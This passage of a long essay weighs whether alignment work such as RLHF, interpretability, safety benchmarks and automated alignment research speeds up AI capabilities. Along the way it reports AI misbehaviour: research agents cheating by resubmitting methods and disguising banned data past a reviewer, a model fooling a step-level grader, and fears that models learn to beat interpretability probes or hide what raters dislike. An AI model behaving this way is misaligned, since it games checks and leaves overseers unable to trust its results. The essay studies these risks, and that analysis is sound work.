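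ChatGPT's effect on the race is also difficult to express in weeks. If it drew in a company that would have entered a year later anyway, it added one competitor for a year, but if that company would otherwise have stayed out, it added one permanently. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks comes mostly from thinking about investment, and Habryka's small chance of a huge effect is a rough attempt to include the rest.

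### Would it have come anyway?

Christiano said that OpenAI's alignment team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that someone else would have done it once it did. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long, instead of how much it created. That is a better question, and it can lead to a much smaller estimate. He thought ChatGPT took off because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That release came in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT made the public notice about 15 weeks early. It would have brought powerful AI forward by less than that, because progress depends on more than money.

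This makes Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks look high, but it assumes that GPT-4 would have caused the same stir without ChatGPT before it. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002, which followed instructions far better than the original GPT-3, since at least March 2022, and it hadn't caused a similar stir. A GPT-4 that OpenAI offered only to developers might not have caused one either.

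Habryka's main evidence is that other laboratories took a long time to adopt RLHF. He argued that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he didn't count it because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He was looking for RLHF teams in organisations that Christiano hadn't influenced. A team at DeepMind wouldn't have been a clean example either, because Irving, who built up OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models, had moved there.

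Conjecture, a London AI safety company, made a more general version of this argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published three weeks after Christiano's post. It argued that markets become efficient only when people with the right information compete hard. Few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that looks obvious in hindsight might have gone unused for years. This is persuasive for 2020 to 2022 but much weaker for the years since, when every large AI company has had strong reasons to find whatever makes chatbots better.

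But ChatGPT created much of that pressure. If ChatGPT couldn't have succeeded without RLHF, the pressure to invent RLHF would have taken longer to arrive without it. Christiano's reply therefore works only if someone could have set off the boom with a chatbot trained in some other way.

The ingredients for a chatbot without RLHF were certainly available. Several groups published ways of tuning models to follow instructions at about the same time as OpenAI. By early 2022 Google had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF. Character.AI's chatbots, which play fictional characters, impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on tuning with role-play conversations, though outsiders couldn't rule out that the company also used RLHF. Some alternatives worked less well. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two of other groups' public instruction collections, the results were worse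 than their own supervised model. But this mostly shows the value of good examples of what customers want, which a company can collect without reinforcement learning.

LaMDA complicates both men's arguments. Google, a rival of OpenAI, built this capable chatbot without RLHF, as Christiano would expect. But the company hadn't offered it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic was holding back a chatbot of its own. Reluctance to launch may have delayed chatbots more than any lack of RLHF did. If so, OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT mattered a lot, and alignment research is less clearly to blame for it.

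Habryka took Sydney, Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot, as evidence that the alternative to RLHF wasn't economically viable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF, and offered to bet that if the company tried more supervised training instead, Sydney would keep failing far worse than ChatGPT. By then, people had spent months trying hard to make ChatGPT misbehave, with much less disastrous results.

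Sydney is still a poor test of RLHF, because it differed from ChatGPT in many other ways. It could search the web, and users planted pages for it to find. It also ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed that March, so the two didn't share an underlying model. Microsoft may also simply have tuned it badly, as others argued. Nor was Sydney strictly unsellable. Microsoft kept the product running and limited the length of conversations, the kind of crude fix that Christiano thought could do quite a lot. At most, the episode suggests that a company without good RLHF would have had a rougher launch.

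Another commenter argued that the reply led to a dilemma. If people would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would also have come anyway, and Christiano's work was neutral. If they wouldn't have, the work did harm by speeding up capabilities. Habryka had similarly recalled that, before ChatGPT, people defended their work on RLHF by saying it probably wouldn't happen otherwise.

Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters. By the dilemma's logic, he said, scaling up language models would also be neutral, since someone would have done it anyway, and hardly anybody who worries about AI believes that. Most contributions to science and engineering make something happen earlier. If RLHF did speed up capabilities, that is a drawback to weigh against its benefits, but it doesn't by itself make the work harmful. He thought it was valuable to do RLHF early so that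 researchers could start on the next thing. It also pushed people towards a clean method in which developers can change what the model gets rewarded for, and away from cruder hacks.

This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it makes the value of RLHF depend on what researchers did with the head start. The next step was methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human can judge questions too hard to judge alone. Christiano admitted that he had expected these methods to start working on models much smaller than the largest GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about a factor of a hundred. Most of the follow-up work went poorly on GPT-3 and started to work only later. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models. He calls this the most compelling argument against his impact. It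 means that some of the head start was of little use, though it doesn't show that the work did harm.

### Slower now, faster later?

Christiano's other reply is that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. For the same reason, he would much rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. An industry that spends $1 billion on a training run can easily multiply that by ten, and would do so just as AI was becoming dangerous. That is harder for an industry already spending $10 billion. He also expects most useful safety work to happen late, when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study, so he values time at the end more than time at the start. He thinks these effects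 cancel most of what the world would gain from avoiding RLHF.

Christiano adds that it generally seems unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. One commenter replied that it would be better still to close the overhang and then collectively decide not to rush forward. That is true, but Christiano is talking about a world where nobody has made that decision.

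Conjecture makes two objections. One is that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example is getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone knew about this technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on language models. Once it became widely known, companies started training their models to do it, and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture thinks the delay between discovery and publicity slowed progress drastically, though it gives no figure.

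The example supports Christiano's view almost as well. The delay did last years, but when the news got out, existing models improved immediately, without new training, which is the sort of jump he worries about. The example does show that an overhang can last a long time if few people know about it or those who do aren't trying to exploit it.

Closing an overhang early is harmless only if someone was bound to close it before AI became dangerous, and if closing it doesn't attract money or ideas that would otherwise have stayed away. ChatGPT fails the second condition badly, because correcting the public's view of language models brought in new companies and new money. So Christiano's claim that a delay would mostly cancel itself out looks too strong for ChatGPT. It is more convincing for a technique that researchers use quietly and investors never hear about.

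Progress often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until gains from the approach slow. Conjecture's other objection is that even a small early push on such a curve has large consequences later, and could bring catastrophe significantly sooner.

An early push to capabilities can create a gap in capability that grows over time without bringing the date of dangerous AI any further forward. Suppose capability stands at 100 on some scale, doubles every year, and becomes dangerous at 102,400, which is ten doublings away. Now an alignment researcher finds something that raises it to 105. After ten years, capability would be 107,520 instead of 102,400, so the gap would have grown from 5 to 5,120. But capability would pass 102,400 only 26 days sooner, which is the same head start the push gave at the beginning. The head start also stays constant on an S-shaped curve, and on any other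 curve where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. On these curves, an early push could bring catastrophe forward by years only if it were large enough to equal years of everyone else's work.

Conjecture's conclusion could still hold if the push changes the rate of growth as well as the level. If growth in the example became permanently 2–5% faster, the ten-year path would be about 10 to 25 weeks shorter, and a longer path would be shortened by more. ChatGPT could have raised the growth rate by starting a race, since companies that fear falling behind may raise their budgets faster every year. Habryka's worry about race dynamics concerns this rate, and it is probably the best reason to think Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT is too low. It is much harder to see how RLHF alone would have raised the rate before there was a product to race over.

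Conjecture also argues that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration because others would have caused it anyway, the accelerations add up. They do, on any kind of curve, and the field should count them together. Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. That work brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it too easily, and any one group can go ahead without consulting the others. The rule is sensible for someone choosing what to work on next. It has less force against Christiano's claim that past RLHF work did little harm, because that claim is an estimate, which can be right or wrong.

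### Spending since 2023

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending is up 77% from $410 billion the year before. Not all of this is for AI, but the four companies now plan to spend more in one year than the top of Habryka's range for the whole industry in 2023.

These figures are consistent with Habryka's view, but also with Christiano's. Next to them, $10 billion is small if it was a single addition, but it could have been very important if it started the growth. If Christiano is right that fundamentals matter more than particular events, spending would have risen steeply either way. Language models were getting better quickly, they could do work that people pay for, and companies with a great deal of cash would have noticed. We can see from the totals that investors came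 to believe in AI. To learn how much sooner ChatGPT made them believe it, we'd need to know what they would have done without it, and we can't learn that from spending in the years after the launch.

The growth does seem to weaken the hardware form of the overhang argument, in which chips pile up while people neglect AI and then allow a sudden leap. Companies build chips and data centres because they expect to use them, and much of the computing power that AI companies have today exists because of the boom. If the boom had come later, less would have been available when it began. Ordinary improvements in chips would have continued, so a delay would have left some overhang, but too little to cancel most of the time gained.

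The figures also partly support Christiano. He wanted spending to be high before AI became dangerous, so that there would be less room for a sudden increase. Spending is much higher now, and the title of *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* refers to a shift from spare capacity to shortage, which is roughly what he would have hoped for. But a planned rise of 77% in one year means companies still have plenty of room to increase spending quickly. Higher spending hasn't yet brought the slower, steadier growth that was supposed to justify the early start.

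The same essay treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI, even though Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, many strong researchers, enormous amounts of data and products that reach most internet users. It suggests that Google's established products have held it back more than they have helped. If that is right, a company can have almost everything it needs and still take years to use it, so a delay in RLHF might have lasted longer than the overhang argument implies.

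## Which other kinds of alignment research speed up AI?

RLHF may have been an exception, because it made language models easy to use when the public had hardly noticed them, and few research projects have that opportunity. If no other alignment research has had a similar effect, the critics are right only about RLHF.

Other alignment work could speed up AI by making models more capable or easier to sell, or by making research cheaper. The evidence for this is fairly good for methods that replace or help human raters and thinner for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and there is hardly any for theory.

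### Replacing and helping the raters

Comparing answers takes people a long time, and eventually they will have to judge work they don't understand. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, which addresses both problems. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and then a model, instead of a person, judges which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic used AI judgements for harmlessness and human ones for helpfulness.

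Developers can use the method for goals other than harmlessness, for example by telling the judge to prefer better essays. But alignment researchers aren't solely responsible for AI feedback. Once models could follow instructions, asking one to grade another was an obvious idea, and by 2023 academics were doing it simply to compare chatbots on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Alignment research on AI feedback probably made post-training cheaper a little sooner than it would otherwise have become.

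Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. It is meant to improve safety, because a system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of. In 2023 OpenAI tested it on competition maths and found that it also improved capability. One model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model picked one. The second model picked a correct solution 78% of the time when it had learned from people's judgements of every step, compared with 72% when it had learned only from final answers.

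It's much less clear that process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, led to reasoning models. Some alignment researchers took OpenAI's o1 as proof that this method improves ability and safety together, but OpenAI hasn't said in its public documents whether it trained o1 this way. DeepSeek did describe how it trained R1, and it listed process supervision among its failed attempts because steps were hard to define and the model learned to fool the grader.

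Another approach is to give human graders an AI assistant. In 2024 OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. People who reviewed code with its help did better than people without it 60% of the time. A tool that finds bugs for a grader will also find them for a programmer, so this work has commercial uses. It may also remove an obstacle that developers haven't fully met yet. Once models do work that contractors can't judge, a company that trains on ratings needs better judges to make further progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note in *Safetywashing* that critics call such research late-stage capabilities work for this reason. The need for better judges is a prediction, though, and in maths and code developers can so far rely heavily on known answers and automatic tests.

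### Looking inside models

For years, the worry that interpretability would help developers build better models was mostly theoretical. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives a real example, a design from December 2022 called Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, which interpretability work inspired. H3 can handle longer texts than transformers, the design behind most language models. Its designers noticed that a family of models that rivals transformers was bad at recalling an earlier word and at comparing words across a text. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had already studied the induction head, a mechanism inside transformers that does roughly these things, and H3 was an attempt to give the rival family the same skills.

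Other researchers replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability with advances, and that none of those advances had been used in the leading models or had held up at larger scale. That was a good reply in 2023, but it's slightly weaker now. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-wrote Mamba, a better-known design that was also tested on an induction task, and some companies have since released models that combine Mamba layers with transformer layers. Still, interpretability was only one of several influences, and the designers might well have found the same weaknesses by trial and error. The effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably tiny.

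Another reply to the defenders is that by 2023 interpretability had done as little for alignment as for capabilities. One critic counted far more papers that used it for capabilities than for safety. Its small effect on capabilities isn't reassuring if it helped alignment even less.

Researchers have since begun to use interpretability in training. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to detect a property, such as whether the model is making something up. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists several approaches. A developer can add the probe's score to the loss and backpropagate through the probe, which gives the model strong signals about how to break it. Or the developer can use the score only as a reward in reinforcement learning,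 so that the model gets no direct information about how the probe works. The developer can also alter the model's internals during training.

Some safety researchers call this the most forbidden technique. They mainly fear that a model will learn to score well on the probe, and that developers will lose an independent check on its alignment. This concern would apply even if the technique had no effect on how fast AI develops.

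But the technique also has commercial appeal. Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, wants to replace much of the guesswork in training. Its co-founder Thomas McGrath wrote in February 2026 that training is "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket". In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he and his colleague Dan Balsam presented a proof of concept that reduces hallucinations with probes and reinforcement learning. In June Goodfire published a method for revealing and shaping, before training starts, what a model will learn from its data.

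A model that makes fewer things up is better aligned and also a better product. A way to predict what training will do could have wider effects, because it would prevent failed runs whatever the developer was trying to teach the model. If it works at scale, it would be the clearest case yet of interpretability speeding up capabilities. But Goodfire has an interest in making its methods sound powerful, and a proof of concept on hallucinations is a long way from changing how the leading companies train their models.

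### Tests, and what they measure

Building a test can affect AI progress even though it doesn't itself improve a model, because developers compete on tests and train towards them. If a "safety" test mostly measures general ability, a company can raise its score by building a more capable model, and a safety researcher trying to raise the score may end up doing ordinary capabilities research.

Ren and his colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, checked how often this happens. They took 26 chat models, up to about the size of Llama-3 70B, and collected their results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal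 component, or $PC_1$. The capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Suppose there were only two tests, each with a weight of 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42$. In the real data, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among 27 models without chat training.

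The team then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, scored so that higher means safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
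|---|---|---|---|
| Answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Oversight of abler systems | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Oversight of abler systems | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Older kinds of trick question | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
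| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Social bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks | TAP (written by an AI) | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Jailbreaks | GCG (computed suffixes) | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
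| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Lacking weapons knowledge | WMDP, cyber | −86.0% | −85.7% |

For comparison, the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and scores on the SAT and ACT maths exams correlate at 81.5%. So MT-Bench, ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability about as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined do the same. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

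The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, has a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across the chat models, while another, the root mean square calibration error, has a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds two things together:

$$\text{Brier} = E\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + E\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

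Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores $0 + 0.09$. One that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores worse, at $0 + 0.24$. The first term measures calibration, and the second mostly rewards being right. The other measure uses only the first term.

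The study is good evidence about which tests are redundant but weaker evidence about which research speeds up AI. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but someone who raises a model's score may have done so with a narrow fix that doesn't make the model more capable in general. The correlation does show that ordinary scaling would have raised the score anyway, so the work added little safety beyond what scaling would have brought. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that scaling doesn't solve, and jailbreaks and sycophancy look like good candidates.

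A low correlation also doesn't prove that work on a problem has no spillover. Customers may pay more for a chatbot that strangers can't easily manipulate, even if it is no cleverer. And with only 26 models, a correlation has to be about 40% in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so many of the small negative correlations in the table could really be zero.

The models are also from 2024 or earlier. Ren and his colleagues advise repeating the analysis as new training techniques spread, because widely adopted techniques can change which safety properties improve with scale. Their verdict on GPQA has held up. The benchmark's creators presented it partly as a tool for research on overseeing more capable AI systems, and AI companies now routinely report it as a test of scientific reasoning.

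The paper also criticises alignment theory as a counterproductive guide for machine learning research, because plausible verbal arguments did badly at predicting which tests would correlate with a model's ability. But a poor guide doesn't necessarily speed up AI. The paper accepts that speculation can help people foresee failures, and gives the example of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. No product seems to owe much to this kind of theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did a lot of it, has long kept some of its ideas secret in case they help developers. Some other researchers think it is too cautious, but outsiders can't settle that without seeing the ideas.

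Theory has had one indirect effect, though, because Christiano developed RLHF partly for reasons that came from thinking about systems that didn't exist yet. Theoretical work can be harmless in itself and still lead someone to build something commercially valuable.

### Is the overlap a good thing?

Some alignment researchers welcome the overlap with capabilities and argue for seeking out methods with a negative alignment tax, which make a system more capable by aligning it. In their survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, a significant majority rejected the idea that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive. Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capabilities work.

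The argument's premise is that companies will keep building more powerful AI because trillions of dollars are at stake. Only conscientious developers will use an alignment method that makes products worse, and they will fall behind their competitors. If a method makes products better, even careless developers will use it out of self-interest. A method that improves both safety and capability would therefore be better than one that improves safety by the same amount but leaves capability unchanged. The ideal method would remove the risk of extinction and be so useful that no company could compete without it.

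The premise about adoption is right, as the spread of RLHF shows. Most of the companies that adopted it weren't acting out of concern about extinction. But a company can adopt a technique without its safety benefit. Suppose an AI agent thinks through the consequences of an action before it acts. It can check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes a little longer than checking only whether the action will work, so a company in a hurry can leave out the ethical check. Similarly, a company using RLHF could tell its raters to reward only helpfulness. It would probably lose no sales, and might please the customers who complain about refusals.

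Even when alignment work improves a product, a company that could gain more capability by spending the money elsewhere gives up that extra capability.

A critic of RLHF would add that a negative alignment tax is the same thing as spillover, and this seems correct. Both terms describe an alignment method that makes AI more useful, but people who say "negative tax" are thinking of the wider adoption that follows, while people who say "spillover" are thinking of the lost time. Which matters more depends largely on whether the safety benefit will last until AI becomes dangerous. The advocates' best example, RLHF, weakens their case here, because they say it probably won't scale to much more powerful systems. The robust techniques they want are worth looking for, but they acknowledge that none exist yet.

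### Automating alignment research

The newest source of spillover is AI that does alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether models that already help build their successors could help alignment researchers as much. In an accompanying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they did better than human researchers.

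In August, Anthropic followed this with a larger experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, with a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for each. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and, once a monitor had approved the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard.

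The score on each safety test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which drops sharply if any one score is low. A method that closes 75%, 75% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 38%, although the ordinary average is 53%.

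According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On all seven failures the researchers tackled, the agents overtook the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, whose scores are partly luck. But the agents cost less. Running five of them for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, while one person's eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

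The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full process, closes 72%. Sonnet's result is less impressive than it sounds because it optimised its score on the same kind of automated audit that the team used to compare the two versions of Opus 4.8.

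The team caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 proposed methods. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck. In a few, an agent disguised banned training data to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating.

The same tools could almost certainly do capabilities research. Very little in the loop of reading, proposing, training and scoring depends on the tests being about safety, and a developer could replace them with maths or coding tests. Anthropic has released the software for anyone to use. Some of the findings also apply to organising AI researchers in general. Without the shared forum, the agents fixing sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, and removing the literature review lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. These are single runs, so the results are only suggestive,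 but they would be just as useful to a team automating capabilities research.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the alignment methods made the models more capable. The team rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions, but its check would not have excluded one that raised them. That was reasonable for avoiding an alignment tax, but someone worried about spillover would also have to check for gains.

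The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* described the study as a possible step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The study probably did little to hasten this, since AI companies were already automating their own research with far more resources. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. A published method for fixing sycophancy in small models adds little to that automation. The study could make more difference to outsiders, who can now copy a working system instead of building one.

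The safety benefit is also uncertain, because automation helps most with the parts of alignment research that resemble capabilities research. *Alignment is not solved* argues that even if AI never acquires good research taste, alignment researchers will get far more done once it does all the machine learning engineering. That's plausible, but capabilities researchers need the same engineering, and they can usually tell sooner whether it worked. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test, while the worst failures may appear only after a system has been working alone for days.

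Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) have a deeper worry about the parts of alignment research that are hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that even if the AI systems doing this research don't deliberately sabotage it, they could produce a convincing safety case with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe. Chen and his colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and that their agents have nothing to work towards when nobody has built a test for a failure.

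Some safety researchers propose making AI better at the skills that alignment research lacks, such as philosophical reasoning and judging questions with no known answer. They hope this will speed up AI's ability to do safety work more than it speeds up its dangerous abilities. But poor judgement on messy questions also holds back AI research in general, so progress on it would speed up that research too. Defenders sometimes answer that companies spend so much on capabilities that a few safety researchers can't add anything. If that is true, it's hard to see how those researchers could improve the same skills enough to help alignment.

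## Does fixing visible safety problems lead developers to release sooner?

Alignment research could hasten dangerous AI even if it doesn't make any model more capable or more attractive to customers. Suppose a company is holding back a powerful, fully trained model because of a safety problem. Solving that problem gives the company one less reason to delay the model's release.

### Wei Dai's argument

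Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) turned this into a general argument about what safety researchers should work on. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, divides safety problems into legible and illegible ones, or more plainly, visible and hidden ones. Legible problems are clear enough to company leaders and policymakers that they probably won't release an AI system, or let others release it, while the problems look unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release a system without solving them.

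If leaders delay release only until the visible problems are solved, solving one brings the release date forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones, much as capabilities research would. Dai concludes that, for someone worried about extinction, work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value. Work on hidden problems doesn't bring the release date forward. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then delay release until someone solved it.

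Dai thought of the argument while trying to work out why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised that he really wanted more people working on problems that companies don't notice.

His examples of visible problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons and one that announces a wish to exterminate humanity. He was reluctant to give examples of hidden problems, because people who can't see a problem tend to conclude that it doesn't exist. Many of the hidden problems he has in mind are philosophical, such as what a very powerful AI should do about unsettled moral questions. A commenter suggested gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of society bit by bit even though each AI system does what its owner wants.

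How much solving a problem speeds up a release depends on which problem is delaying the release. Suppose a model is ready in March except for two visible safety problems. Researchers are on course to solve one by June and the other by September, so the company will release in September. If extra researchers solve the first in April, the release date stays the same, but if they solve the second in July, the company releases two months sooner. So work on a visible problem does the harm Dai describes only if that problem is the last one outstanding and the company would have waited for it.

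### Do companies wait for the problems they can see?

Several commenters doubted that fixing visible safety problems leads developers to release sooner. One called this idea "the halt assumption" and pointed out that alignment problems are plainly unsolved already and nobody is halting. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if somebody had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

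Dai replied that one can replace "visible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up release", and the conclusion still follows. This makes the argument valid but much narrower. If very few problems hold up release, very little safety work does harm in this way. One commenter, for example, assumed Carlsmith would be working on the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, and thought a mediocre document was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. If so, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, and the document would be worse.

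Others objected to dividing problems so cleanly into visible and hidden ones. A company's researchers may know about a problem that its board doesn't, and a whole industry may know about one that lawmakers don't. Dai says he simplified a spectrum into two categories, but the simplification matters because trying to solve a half-visible problem often makes it fully visible, by producing experiments whose failures everyone can see. One commenter gave the example of jailbreaks. If defences against them keep failing, the results support a more cautious policy, whatever the researchers were hoping for.

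Problems also tend to become easier to work on as they become visible. Researchers can reproduce a visible problem in a small model deliberately trained to misbehave, then test remedies on it. Dai compares visible and hidden problems as if both were equally easy to make progress on, and they usually aren't. I think this is the most damaging objection to his advice, though not to his account of how release dates move. He anticipates part of it, suggesting that Christiano could defend RLHF by saying that people must solve some visible problems before less visible ones, such as how to supervise systems more able than their supervisors. Dai doubts that this dependence is as strong as Christiano thinks, and asks whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer to work on.

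Companies also have the most reason to solve visible problems themselves, as Nielsen argues in discussing safety supplied by the market. One more outside researcher may therefore hardly change the release date.

The advice could do harm if people followed it carelessly. One commenter said the post had led them to care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological and similar threats from AI. If companies don't hold back models until visible safety problems are fixed, one may release a model that helps people make pathogens, and people will die from a problem that was visible before release.

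Another commenter thought that progress on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and worried about this more than about release timing. Their main example was RLHF, where a model that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide whatever they would dislike.

### When competition uses up the safety gain

Dai imagines a company that waits until a problem looks solved. A company may instead treat safety as something to trade against performance, and then a better safety method lets it take the same risk with a more powerful system. Economists call this risk compensation. Seat belts, for example, may lead some drivers to go faster. (A separate argument, that safety measures merely postpone failures and make them larger, matters most to people who already expect catastrophe.)

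Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modeled this for AI in 2022, and Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies AI competition, turned their safety-performance tradeoff model into an interactive web tool. In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve. The more risk it accepts, the more capable its system will be if no disaster happens, and the more it stands to earn. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system of any given performance is safer than before. But competition pushes each company to move along the new curve to a riskier and more capable system, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

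A small race with invented numbers shows how. Two companies choose how capable to make their systems. Each company's chance of causing a disaster is $c$ times its performance $p$, its chance of winning the market is its share of the total performance, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Company 1 therefore maximises

$$(1-cp_1)(1-cp_2)\,\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

Company 1 raises its performance until the extra risk just cancels the better chance of winning. When the two companies are alike, this happens where

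$$\frac{c}{1-cp} = \frac{1}{2p}, \quad\text{so}\quad cp = \frac{1}{3}$$

Each company runs a one-in-three risk, whatever $c$ is. If each unit of performance adds a risk of 1 in 30, both companies choose a performance of 10. If a breakthrough halves the risk per unit to 1 in 60, both choose 20, so AI becomes twice as capable but no safer.

The result changes if the companies can't go faster. Suppose nobody can build a system with performance above 10. Both companies were already at this limit, so the breakthrough halves each company's risk, from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6. If the limit is 15, they use part of the gain to go faster, and each company's risk falls only to 1 in 4. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care about safety, because such companies already go as fast as they can. Small improvements are more likely to backfire among companies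 that are somewhat careful and have room to speed up.

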